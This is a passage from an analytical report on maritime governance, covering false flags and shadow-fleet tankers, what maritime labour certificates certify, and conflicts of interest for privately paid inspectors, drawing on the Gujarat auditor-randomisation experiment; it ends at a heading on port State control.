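Some owners never register with the State whose flag they fly. They paint its name on the stern, broadcast its code and carry forged certificates. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO had identified 587 ships under false flags by late November 2026, up from 529 in April, and that nearly 40 States had reported misuse of their flags. Criminals also run fake registries, with websites that imitate a maritime authority's. Infomarine's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* reports that at least 12 ships of the shadow fleet broadcast that they were Tongan, although Tonga had not run an international registry for over 20 years.

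These ships make up under 1 per cent of the world's larger ships, but their crews are in a particularly bad position. A sailor with unpaid wages has no flag State to complain to, and no flag State has had the cabins inspected or the insurance checked.

A false flag also removes the owner's main legal protection. Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea allows any State's warships to board a ship without nationality, and European navies have begun to use this power. On 1 December 2026 an EU force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. Deregistration can also leave a ship open to boarding. Cameroon stated that it had removed the tanker *Smyrtos* from its register nearly three weeks before British forces seized it, according to BlackSeaNews' *Камерун вимагає прибрати згадки про його прапор*, a Ukrainian news report.

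The consequences of a boarding vary considerably. EU forces confirmed on 13 November that the *Midag* was flying a false flag in the Mediterranean, then let it sail on (The Insider, *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker*, 2026). France held the stateless *DF Peak* at Réunion for six weeks and released it after a fine of about $1 million (The Maritime Executive, *France Releases Stateless Tanker DF Peak After $1M Fine*, 2026). A tanker's owner might well treat that as a cost of doing business.

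Many owners have responded by moving to a real flag whose government will defend them. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers* (2026) reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 tankers that had joined the Russian register since January 2025, most of them already under sanctions. By September 2026, ships under the Russian flag delivered 36 per cent of the oil that Russia's shadow fleet carried, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). The number of falsely flagged ships in that fleet had fallen from 120 to 48, even as the IMO's worldwide count rose. The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet* reports that Russia is now speeding up registration to shield more ships. A stricter genuine-link rule would not help here, because a tanker that carries Russian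 oil under the Russian flag has as close a link to its flag State as most ships have.

### Proposals for reform

The IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines on ship registration in April 2026, a year ahead of schedule. They advise registries to verify a ship's ownership, classification, insurance and previous papers before granting a flag. Maritimafrica's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration* notes that no binding international framework for registration exists, and the guidelines do not create one. They should help a registry that forgers have fooled, but a registry operator that makes its money by not checking can ignore them.

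Registries can also warn one another about ships they have refused or removed. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and others already share this information through a group, which expelled the Cook Islands in 2025. But the group had only 13 members when RUSI wrote, and a tanker owner refused by its members can still register the ship with any outside registry that will accept it.

RUSI wants the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, to examine ship registries when it evaluates countries. The Task Force publishes its findings, and a bad report can damage a country's standing with foreign banks. A government that earns very little from its registry would then have a strong reason to clean it up or close it. But the Task Force's standards on this point cover United Nations sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction,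 so they fit ships trading with North Korea much better than those carrying Russian crude, which the UN has not sanctioned.

The boldest proposal, from the lawyers who stress willingness, would let other States refuse to recognise the exclusive jurisdiction of a flag State that is plainly unwilling to control its ships. The ship would keep its registration and nationality, but the flag State could no longer stop other States from exercising jurisdiction over it. These lawyers reason that States gave each other exclusive control over their own ships on the understanding that they would exercise it. There are old precedents of a sort. In 1826, for example, Britain authorised its navy to seize armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities could not restrain them.

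*Saiga* is an obvious obstacle. The Tribunal asked whether a State may "refuse to recognize the nationality of the ship", but framed its answer in terms of challenging the validity of a registration. Supporters reply that a State can decline to defer to a registration without challenging its validity, and that the Tribunal ruled only on the latter. Given the question the Tribunal asked, that reading is a stretch. Barnes takes the orthodox view that even evidence of a complete lack of control does not entitle other States to disregard a flag.

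There is also the practical objection that a navy could use the power to board ships against rivals if its own government decides which flag States are unwilling to act, and most of the world's tonnage sails under flags that somebody distrusts. Supporters accept that States would first have to report the facts to the flag State, approach its government at a high level and give it a chance to act. If a small State's contractor has misbehaved, that contact may well lead the State to cancel the registration, which would make the new doctrine unnecessary. Applying the doctrine against Russia would be dangerous. Russian warships have escorted tankers, and Russia detained the Greek-owned *Green Admire* as it left an Estonian port in 2025. France and Britain were due to host talks in Paris on 4 December 2026 about further boardings. Boardings so far have relied mainly on the older and safer ground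 that the ship has no nationality.

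## What a maritime labour certificate certifies

A ship that passes the flag State's inspection receives a maritime labour certificate, and a copy hangs where the crew can read it. Readers can easily infer more from the certificate than its wording supports.

### What the form states

The ILO's model form states that inspectors have verified the ship "to be in compliance with the requirements of the Convention" and with an attached declaration, and that working and living conditions "were found to correspond" to the flag State's national requirements implementing the MLC. It also gives the date the inspection ended. The certificate records what inspectors had found by that date and does not certify that the ship complies today, so a ship can have a certificate valid for another four years while its crew has gone unpaid for three months.

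Inspectors also check the ship against national law, not the treaty itself. On the *Marit*, the Liberian-flagged bulk carrier, they would apply Liberia's rules. Liberia declares in the attached document that these rules fully embody the MLC. If Liberia is wrong, the *Marit* can pass an honest inspection and still fall short of the MLC. The ILO's *Guidelines for flag State inspections under the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2021) advise inspectors who notice a gap in national law to ask the authority about it and suggest improvements. Under the guidelines, the ILO's own supervisors judge whether a State has implemented the treaty properly.

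### Which ships and which subjects

A ship needs a certificate if it measures 500 gross tons or more and either makes international voyages or works from a port, or between ports, in a country other than its flag State. The *Marit*, at 30,000 gross tons, is far above the threshold. A ship that trades only along the coast of its flag State doesn't need a certificate, although its owner may ask for one. Ships without certificates must still meet the same national rules, and the flag State must inspect them at least every three years. A State that has not ratified the MLC cannot issue the certificate. Some of these States issue certificates of "voluntary compliance", but the treaty does not provide for these, as the ILO (2019) explains in its FAQ.

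Before certifying a ship, the flag State must inspect and approve 16 matters:

- **Recruitment:** minimum age, medical certificates, qualifications, employment agreements, and the use of licensed or regulated recruitment agencies
- **Work:** hours of work or rest, the number of crew, and payment of wages
- **Life on board:** accommodation, recreational facilities, and food and catering
- **Protection:** health and safety, medical care on board, and procedures for complaints
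- **Insurance or other financial security:** one for sending abandoned crews home, and one for the shipowner's liability when seafarers die or are disabled

The list originally had 14 entries, and the 2014 amendments added the two kinds of financial security. Later amendments have changed the rules under the existing headings. The 2022 amendments, for example, cover food, medical care and crews' means of contacting people ashore, among other subjects, according to the British government's notice *MGN 706 (M) Maritime labour convention, 2006* (2026). The Shipowners' Club's *The 2006 Maritime Labour Convention* gives 23 December 2024 as the date they came into force internationally.

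Paid leave and social security are not on the list of conditions that the certificate specifically certifies, though inspectors have to check them along with every other requirement of the MLC.

### The declaration of maritime labour compliance

The certificate is valid only with a declaration of maritime labour compliance attached. The flag State writes Part I of the declaration and the shipowner writes Part II.

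In Part I, the State identifies its national rules on each of the 16 matters and, where necessary, summarises them. It must also record any "substantially equivalent" measures and any exemptions it has granted from the rules on accommodation. The MLC includes a partly completed example for an imaginary country. Its entry on minimum age defines night as 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. and bars anyone under 18 from areas marked as hazardous on a cargo ship's plan.

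In Part II, the shipowner explains how the ship will keep to those rules between inspections. The shipowner should state who will check each matter and when, what records they will keep, and what they will do if they find a fault. In the ILO's example, an officer checks the crew's dates of birth at the start of each voyage and records the date of the check. Each seafarer under 18 receives a note listing the work they may not do, and the officer keeps a signed copy. The flag State, or an organisation acting for it, reviews these measures and inspects the ship before certifying Part II.

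The declaration is supposed to help seafarers and inspectors check whether the ship is following the rules, but many declarations have been little help. In 2015 the ILO's Committee of Experts noted that a Part I that only cites legislation often gives too little information, and that many examples of Part II only referred to other documents, which might not be on board.

The rules on working time show why citing a statute in the declaration may not be enough. The MLC lets each State choose between a maximum of 72 hours of work a week and a minimum of 77 hours of rest, which leaves up to 91 of the week's 168 hours for work. If the declaration gives only the statute's number, a sailor cannot tell from it which limit applies, a difference of up to 19 hours of work a week.

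### An inspection on board

Under the ILO's guidelines, the inspector reads earlier reports and the records of inspections in foreign ports before boarding the *Marit*, and looks for faults that the owner has not yet repaired. If the ship already has a certificate, the inspector starts with that and the declaration, and checks whether the crew are following the measures in Part II.

On board, the inspector examines documents such as crew lists, medical certificates, employment agreements, payroll records and work schedules, and tours the cabins, the galley and other areas where the crew live and work. The inspector also interviews a representative number of seafarers in private, at times that fit around their work and rest. To check the minimum age, for example, the inspector compares passports with work schedules, looks for young seafarers in recent accident reports, and then asks the crew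 whether the papers are accurate. Interviews are particularly important for matters such as wages, because a payroll record can look correct even if the crew never received the money.

The ILO calls any inspection "a sampling process" and lets the inspector decide how closely to examine each matter. An inspector can therefore do the job properly and still miss a problem.

After the inspection, the inspector writes a report. The master receives one copy, another goes on the ship's notice board, and the flag State or the organisation acting for it keeps a third. Significant faults and the dates the owner fixed them go into a record that the crew and later inspectors can consult.

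The inspector also sets deadlines for repairs, such as before departure or within 14 days. A single seafarer under 16 may be enough to keep the ship in port. Poor lighting in one cabin can usually be fixed later, unless the fault keeps coming back or is part of a wider safety problem.

The guidelines also let an inspector issue a certificate while some faults remain, provided the inspector has agreed to the owner's repair plan. This is practical, since a ship might otherwise wait in port for a minor spare part. But it is hard to reconcile with the MLC, which requires the flag State to find that all 16 matters meet national rules before it issues a certificate. A new certificate may therefore partly reflect repairs that the owner has promised but not yet made.

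### What inspectors may do, and who may influence them

Under Standard A5.1.4 of the MLC, flag State inspectors may board any ship under their flag, carry out whatever examination, test or inquiry they consider necessary, and order the owner to remedy faults. If they have grounds to believe that the faults are a serious breach of the MLC or a significant danger to the crew, they may forbid the ship to leave port. For a less serious first breach, they may simply give advice.

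The ILO's more detailed, non-mandatory Guideline recommends that inspectors be able to board without notice, question the master, crew and shipowner, demand log books, and take samples of food and drinking water. A State that required notice would depart from the Guideline but not obviously from the Standard.

Shipowners can appeal against an order to repair a ship or keep it in port, and can claim compensation if they prove that inspectors misused their powers. Inspectors must also make all reasonable efforts not to delay a ship unreasonably.

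The Standard also protects inspectors' independence. An inspector may not have a direct or indirect interest in an operation they inspect. The State must give inspectors conditions of employment that protect them from changes of government and improper outside influence, and it may not give them other duties that would compromise their impartiality. Inspectors must keep the source of a complaint confidential and may not hint to the owner that a complaint led to the inspection. Otherwise, on a ship with a crew of twenty, the owner might easily guess who had complained.

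These rules do more to protect an individual inspector from a shipowner than to protect the inspectorate from its own government. A registry that depends on shipowners' fees may still inspect their ships. The State must appoint a "sufficient number" of qualified inspectors, but the Standard doesn't say how many. It requires the State to publish an annual report on its inspections, and the Guideline recommends including the number of ships inspected, the penalties imposed and the ships detained. Those figures would at least make a severe shortage of inspectors visible. Many flag States leave the inspections to private firms, which have their own commercial interests.

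### A certificate from 2027 to 2032

Suppose Liberia inspects the *Marit* and issues its certificate on 1 March 2027 for five years, the longest period the MLC allows. The certificate expires on 1 March 2032. If Liberia plans only one intermediate inspection, it must take place between the certificate's second and third anniversaries, 1 March 2029 and 1 March 2030, and be as thorough as a renewal inspection. The ship therefore never goes more than three years without an inspection. If the intermediate inspection is late, or the inspector does not endorse the certificate after it, the certificate lapses.

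The rules will change while the certificate is valid. The 2025 amendments should take effect on 23 December 2027, less than ten months after Liberia issued the certificate. According to *New amendments to the MLC, 2006*, a notice from the Norwegian classification society DNV, the amendments add no new item to the declaration, but owners should expect to update their procedures in Part II. The *Marit*'s owner will probably have to update its procedures on harassment, for instance.

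A certificate can also remain valid without covering a new requirement. When the 2014 amendments added financial security to the list, the Special Tripartite Committee asked States to keep recognising existing certificates until the first renewal inspection after the change, which could be nearly five years away for some ships.

If inspectors complete the renewal inspection within the last three months of the old certificate, from 1 December 2031, the new certificate can run until 1 March 2037. If they complete it on 1 November 2031, the new certificate can run only until 1 November 2036, and the owner loses four months. If the *Marit* passes in time but the new certificate cannot reach the ship before the old one expires, Liberia may extend the old one by up to five months, to 1 August 2032. A ship that is still at sea and has not had its renewal inspection gets no extension, so owners have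 to plan voyages around the expiry date.

A certificate lapses early if the ship changes flag, if the shipowner stops being responsible for operating the ship, or if the accommodation is substantially altered. If the *Marit* moves to Malta's register on 1 June 2028, its Liberian certificate lapses that day. Malta may issue an interim certificate for up to six months, until 1 December 2028, and must complete a full inspection before that certificate expires.

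An interim certificate offers the crew much less. Inspectors check the 16 matters only "as far as reasonable and practicable". The master must know the MLC's requirements, and the owner must submit the information needed for a declaration and show that the ship has adequate procedures. But the ship doesn't have to carry a declaration while it holds an interim certificate.

The MLC forbids a further interim certificate after the first six months, but the ILO has explained this rule in two ways. In its 2019 answers, the ILO said that a ship may receive an interim certificate only once. Its 2021 guidelines rule out consecutive ones only when the same flag State issues them to the same shipowner. Under the 2021 wording, an owner could perhaps operate a ship on interim certificates for years by changing flags every six months, if each new registry was willing to issue one, as some of the registries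 that accept sanctioned tankers might well be.

### When a State must withdraw a certificate

A certificate lapses automatically, but withdrawing one takes a decision by the flag State or the organisation it has authorised. Under Standard A5.1.3, they must withdraw it if there is evidence that the ship does not comply with the MLC and the owner has not taken the required corrective action. In deciding, they must take into account "the seriousness or the frequency of the deficiencies".

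The MLC doesn't specify how many faults are too many or how serious they must be. If an inspector finds that the *Marit*'s crew has not received wages for three months, and the owner ignores an order to pay, that is probably serious enough on its own. A broken cabin light that the owner fails to repair on time probably isn't, but the same fault at three inspections in a row, along with dirty washrooms and poor food, could be. The ILO's guidelines advise inspectors to consider the danger to the crew, the number of faults, any history of similar ones, and whether the owner repaired earlier faults.

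The Standard is less clear about an owner who repairs every fault after each inspection and then lets it return. Read literally, it doesn't require withdrawal of the certificate, because the owner has taken the corrective action each time. A stricter flag State could argue that a proper correction must also stop the fault from recurring, so frequent faults are evidence that the owner has not corrected them. This seems the better reading, since otherwise the word "frequency" would have little effect.

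Withdrawal is one of several sanctions. An inspector can keep a dangerous ship in port while its certificate is still valid, or refuse to endorse the certificate at the intermediate inspection, in which case it lapses.

### Conditions, management systems and plans

The word "certified" is used for three different things. Certifying a condition means confirming that something met a standard when an inspector checked it, for example that the cabins were large enough or that the crew had received last month's wages. Certifying a management system means confirming that a company has working procedures for finding and correcting its own faults, as certificates under the IMO's International Safety Management Code do. Certifying a plan means confirming only that what someone intends to do looks adequate. A flag State does this when it approves a ship's emergency plan for oil spills.

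The maritime labour certificate contains elements of all three. Its statements about wages, food and cabins concern conditions. Part II of the declaration is largely a plan when the owner first submits it, especially for a new ship whose crew has not yet joined. Inspectors later check whether the crew are following the measures in Part II, which is closer to certifying a management system. An interim certificate relies more on plans, because the owner's procedures and the master's knowledge make up for an incomplete inspection.

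Under the MLC, conditions on board must meet national requirements, and the shipowner must have plans for keeping them compliant. The International Chamber of Shipping's *ILO MLC Frequently Asked Questions* emphasises the plans. In its account, shipowners draw them up, masters carry them out and keep records, and the flag State certifies that they exist and are in operation. This is accurate but incomplete, because an owner with excellent procedures should not receive a certificate if the ship's cabins break the rules.

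The certificate therefore mainly certifies past conditions, with a check on the owner's system to make it plausible that they will last. That check matters more for conditions that change often. Cabins rarely change between inspections, and the certificate lapses if someone substantially alters them, so a finding from March 2027 is still good evidence in June 2028. But wages fall due every month, and hours of rest change every day. For the wages of June 2028, the certificate shows only that the owner had an approved procedure for paying them and had, as far as the inspector could tell, paid the crew properly up to March 2027.

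## Private inspectors and who pays them

The inspector who boards the *Marit* on Liberia's behalf probably works for a private company. A flag State's ships call at ports all over the world, and few governments can afford to keep staff in all of them. Many therefore delegate the work to what the MLC calls a recognized organization. This is usually a firm, but it can be a public body, even one from another country.

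### How a State authorises an organization

Under Standard A5.1.2 of the ILO's Convention, the State must first review whether the organization is competent and independent. The organization has to show that it has:

1. expertise in the relevant parts of the MLC and a working knowledge of how ships operate
2. the ability to keep its staff's expertise up to date
3. knowledge of the national laws and international rules that apply
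4. a size, structure and level of experience that suit the work

All four concern competence. The Standard requires independence but does not define it, and the non-mandatory Guideline adds only that the organization should be "independent and accountable in its operations". Neither text stops the shipowner from choosing the organization or paying it.

The authorisation must at least allow the organization to order the owner to correct faults in working and living conditions, and to inspect a ship when a port State asks. The State must have a system to ensure that the organization does its work adequately, and procedures for overseeing it. The State must also send the ILO an up-to-date list of the organizations it uses and what each may do, and the ILO publishes this list.

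Only the Guideline mentions a written agreement between the State and the organization, and it recommends that the agreement cover the legal basis of the work, reporting and supervision. The Standard also doesn't specify how often the State should re-inspect ships that the organization has passed. A government could probably meet its duty of oversight mostly by reading reports, although it remains "fully responsible" for every inspection.

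### Why classification societies do the work

Most recognized organizations are classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and survey them. About a dozen large societies class more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, dates from 1760, when its customers were London insurers who wanted to know the condition of the ships they were covering. Today the societies' customers are shipowners.

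These firms already have surveyors in the main ports, and shipowners already need them. The Court of Justice of the European Union described the usual order in *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020). A classification society chosen by the owner first issues a class certificate, which confirms that the ship meets the society's own technical rules. Only then can the ship receive the certificates that its flag State requires by law, often from the same society. By the time Liberia needs someone to inspect the *Marit*'s cabins and payroll, the owner has a society under contract, and one visit can cover the hull, engines and working conditions. This saves the owner time in port, but it also means that a surveyor trained to examine hulls may have to question a nervous crew about unpaid wages.

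The owner can move to another classification society if it dislikes the result. A society that refuses a certificate may lose the classification fees for the owner's whole fleet, which are worth far more than one labour inspection. But the society also has a reputation to protect, because insurers, banks and cargo owners rely on its judgement and will stop doing so if ships it has approved keep sinking. How well this restrains the society depends on whether people find out about bad surveys. A tanker that breaks in two is widely reported, but few people learn that a cook worked ninety hours a week on a ship with a clean certificate. Reputation should therefore protect hulls better than it protects wages and rest, though it has sometimes failed to protect hulls too.

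### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had classed the ship since 1998, when it took over from a competitor. A RINA surveyor examined the ship in Sicily a few weeks before it sank, noted corrosion, and left a closer examination for January.

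In 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, the ship's owner and the ship's manager of causing pollution. The judges found that RINA had renewed the ship's class certificate in haste, after an inspection that fell below the profession's standards, and fined it €375,000. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. RINA also shared liability with the other defendants for about €200 million in damages.

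The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker under the Bahamian flag, broke up off Galicia in November 2002 and released more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, had passed the ship in a major survey in China in 2001 and an annual survey in Dubai in May 2002. Spain sued ABS in New York for around $1 billion and lost. In 2012 a US appeals court held that Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless, which is harder to prove than carelessness. The court did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal State any duty at all.

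Both tankers were old and had valid certificates when they sank, but one classification society had to pay part of a huge bill while the other paid no damages to Spain. Much of the difference came from where the cases were heard and what the claimants had to prove. Societies therefore can't predict well what a poor survey will cost them, which makes liability a weaker deterrent.

The EU had regulated these organizations since 1994 and tightened its rules in 2001 and 2009, largely because of the *Erika*. The European Commission now decides which organizations member States may authorise, and assesses each one at least every two years. It can fine an organization up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from the work, or withdraw its recognition. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a recognized organization, and it may not depend heavily on one company for its income. When a ship changes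 society, the old society must hand over the ship's full history, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs.

Switching classification societies to escape a list of repairs is probably the worst abuse, and the rule on changing society makes it much harder. But owners still choose and pay their inspectors. The EU's rules cover certificates under the safety and pollution treaties, and they affect labour certificates only indirectly, because many of the same societies issue both kinds.

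### Suing the inspector

The Panamanian-flagged ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea on the night of 2 February 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA, a classification society based in Genoa, had classed and certified it. Survivors and relatives sued RINA there. RINA replied that it had certified the ferry on Panama's behalf and so shared Panama's immunity from Italian courts. *Classification societies are commercial* (2020), a comment from the shipping law institute IISTL, notes that RINA argued this even though the ferry's owners had chosen and paid it.

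The Genoa court asked the CJEU for guidance, and the CJEU answered that acting for a State is not enough for immunity. The organization must have used powers that private parties don't have, and the CJEU saw little sign that RINA had done so. RINA had worked for a fee under a commercial contract with the shipowner, and Panama had kept the power to choose and interpret the technical rules. If a ship could not sail after losing its certificate, that was because the law barred it, and RINA had no discretion over that. The CJEU left the final decision on immunity to the Genoa court and did not consider whether RINA had been negligent.

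In France's suit against ABS over the *Prestige*, France's highest court had held in 2019 that a classification society might claim immunity for certificates issued on a State's behalf, but not for classification. The CJEU's approach protects societies less, because it treats both as ordinary commercial work in a case like RINA's.

*Rina* concerned safety certificates, but its reasoning should also apply to a surveyor who checks cabins and contracts against a flag State's rules and issues a labour certificate. It is less clear whether the reasoning would apply if the flag State had also authorised the surveyor to forbid a dangerous ship from leaving port, because that looks more like a public power. In any case, lawsuits of this kind follow disasters. A sailor owed two months' wages will pursue the shipowner, and is very unlikely to sue the firm that certified the payroll.

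Governments can also punish an organization by ceasing to recognise it, but courts may limit this too. The EU had recognised the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a State-owned society, since 1998. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned transactions with the Register, closed its ports to ships the Register had certified, and withdrew its recognition. The Maritime Executive's *EU Court Upholds Restrictive Measures Imposed on Russian Maritime Register* (2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 the EU's judges upheld the bans but annulled the withdrawal as disproportionate. The judges reasoned that suspending recognition would have had the same effect without requiring the Register to apply again with no certainty of success.

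The EU had acted because of the war and the Register's ownership, not the quality of its surveys. The ruling probably leaves the Commission free to withdraw recognition for bad work, because the public might need a society that had passed unsafe ships to apply again.

### A certified factory in Karachi

Factories on land have a parallel system called the social audit, a private inspection of working conditions that a buyer usually requires of its supplier and in which the State may play no part. The buyer wants assurance that its supplier treats workers decently, and the factory wants the order, so an auditing firm visits for a few days and writes a report. The factory often pays for the audit, though sometimes the buyer does.

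On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard on working conditions that covers health and safety, child labour and wages. RINA had issued that certificate too, relying on a local firm to inspect the factory.

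A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire at Ali Enterprises. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but a competent one should have noticed whether workers could get out. Survivors' organisations and their supporters filed a complaint against RINA in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but mediation did not produce an agreement that RINA would sign. Factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which collapsed seven months after the fire, had also been through social audits.

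Studies of many audits are more useful than individual cases, such as a fire at a certified factory, for understanding what makes auditors report problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when someone else did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

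The researchers could count only the violations that auditors wrote down, and a low count did not necessarily mean that an auditor had missed some. Factories that pay for their own audits might be better run, and a returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory had fixed them. The researchers adjusted for many differences between factories but could not revisit them to find out what the auditors had missed. An experiment in India included such revisits.

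### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

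But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for two years, 2009 and 2010. The other half continued as before. The reform had four parts:

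1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
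4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the re-check for each pollutant. They divided this difference by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary, so that they could average the results for soot and chemicals on one scale. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

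Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, while the re-checks found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant as meeting the standard.

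The reform cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some cheating or error remained, since auditors still put too many plants just under the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms. Ryan, one of the researchers, says in the MIT Energy Initiative's *New approach to emissions auditing* that under the reform "the plant has no influence over the auditor's subsequent assignments", so the auditor gains nothing by pleasing it.

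Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own research centre, reports a 28 per cent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

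Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their water or electricity, in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

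*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to a funder, describes a second experiment that ran alongside the first. The regulator sent its own inspectors to a random half of a larger group of 961 plants about three times a year instead of 1.4. It cited these plants for violations more than twice as often and issued more warnings of closure, but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In this preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

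The contrast suggests, though not strongly, that better information helps more than extra visits. The estimated effect of the visits was about half that of the audit reform, and the study may have been too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The regulator may also have learned little from the extra visits, since it already had a fair idea which plants were worst.

### What happened when India adopted it

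Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditor nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. This keeps the cost off the public budget and removes most of the reason for auditors to compete by being lenient.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned to projects by "a random assignment method". The rules forbid auditors to have a financial interest in a project or to review their own earlier work. But they leave audit fees to later guidelines, and the supervising agency's listed duties include monitoring auditors' performance but do not mention re-checks. Another clause still refers to audits that an auditor carries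 out "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary on an Indian law blog, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility. India has adopted random assignment, the cheapest part of the reform, nationally, but it is too early to know how much of the reform's benefit this will bring.

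### Which remedies work, and at what price

The evidence is strongest for the full Gujarat package. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year than the old ones, and re-checks add another $180. Together these more than double the price of an audit, though from a very low base. In a broader estimate that includes some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, Duflo and colleagues put costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300. They call these figures "far from definitive", mainly because nobody knows precisely what a unit of pollution costs people in Gujarat.

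The researchers tested the first three parts of the package only together, so it is harder to say which part made the difference. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient will keep getting hired, even with some re-checks. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can bribe the auditor it was assigned. Higher fees alone would probably just make auditors richer. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy started a year later, so the bonus seems to have helped on its own, although this comparison was not randomised.

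Changing auditors regularly and training them better are cheaper, and the study of supplier factories supports both. But Gujarat already limited repeat audits and required strict qualifications, and its auditors still reported false readings on a large scale. These measures are worth having, but they don't remove the auditor's reason to please the client. Making buyers pay for social audits addresses that incentive more directly and moves the cost to companies that can usually afford it. However, a buyer that needs its order delivered on time may not want the audit to find problems either.

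Courts have heard liability cases, but no one has measured whether liability makes surveyors stricter. It also brings years of litigation and higher insurance premiums, which shipowners will ultimately pay for through their fees. Withdrawing an organization's recognition costs the government little directly, but every ship the organization has certified then needs a new inspector, so regulators will be reluctant to withdraw recognition from a large one.

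Inspecting ships differs from inspecting textile plants in two relevant ways. First, the classification market has a few large firms with valuable reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that such markets give inspectors better reasons to be accurate, but add that recent American experience shows reputation can fail even there without oversight. Second, some labour conditions are difficult to re-check. An engineer can remeasure a cabin a week later, and an inspector can compare payslips with bank records, but nobody can measure afterwards how long a sailor slept on a given night.

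Re-checks would still be the easiest part to adopt at sea. Without changing who pays, Liberia could send its own inspectors to a random selection of ships soon after a society had passed them, and publish the results for each society. If inspectors visited one ship in five and each visit cost about as much as the original inspection, total inspection costs would rise by roughly a fifth, plus travel.

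Random assignment would be more disruptive. The State would collect a fixed fee from the owner and choose among the societies it has authorised. The *Marit* might then need one society for its hull and another for its labour inspection, with two visits instead of one, and the assigned society might have no suitable surveyor in the next port. A registry that tried this alone could also lose ships to registries that let owners choose. The risk would be much lower if the three largest registries did it at the same time.

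## Inspection of foreign ships by port States

Port State control is the inspection of foreign ships in port by officers who don't depend on the shipowner for business. A surveyor who inspects a ship for its flag State usually works for a firm that the owner has chosen and pays. But the owner cannot choose the port State's officer, and can hardly take the ship elsewhere once it has docked. The Paris MoU (2026), the regional agreement for most of Europe's coast and Canada, describes port State control as enforcement for cases "where the owner and flag State have failed in their responsibility".

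### From the *Amoco Cadiz* to nine regional agreements

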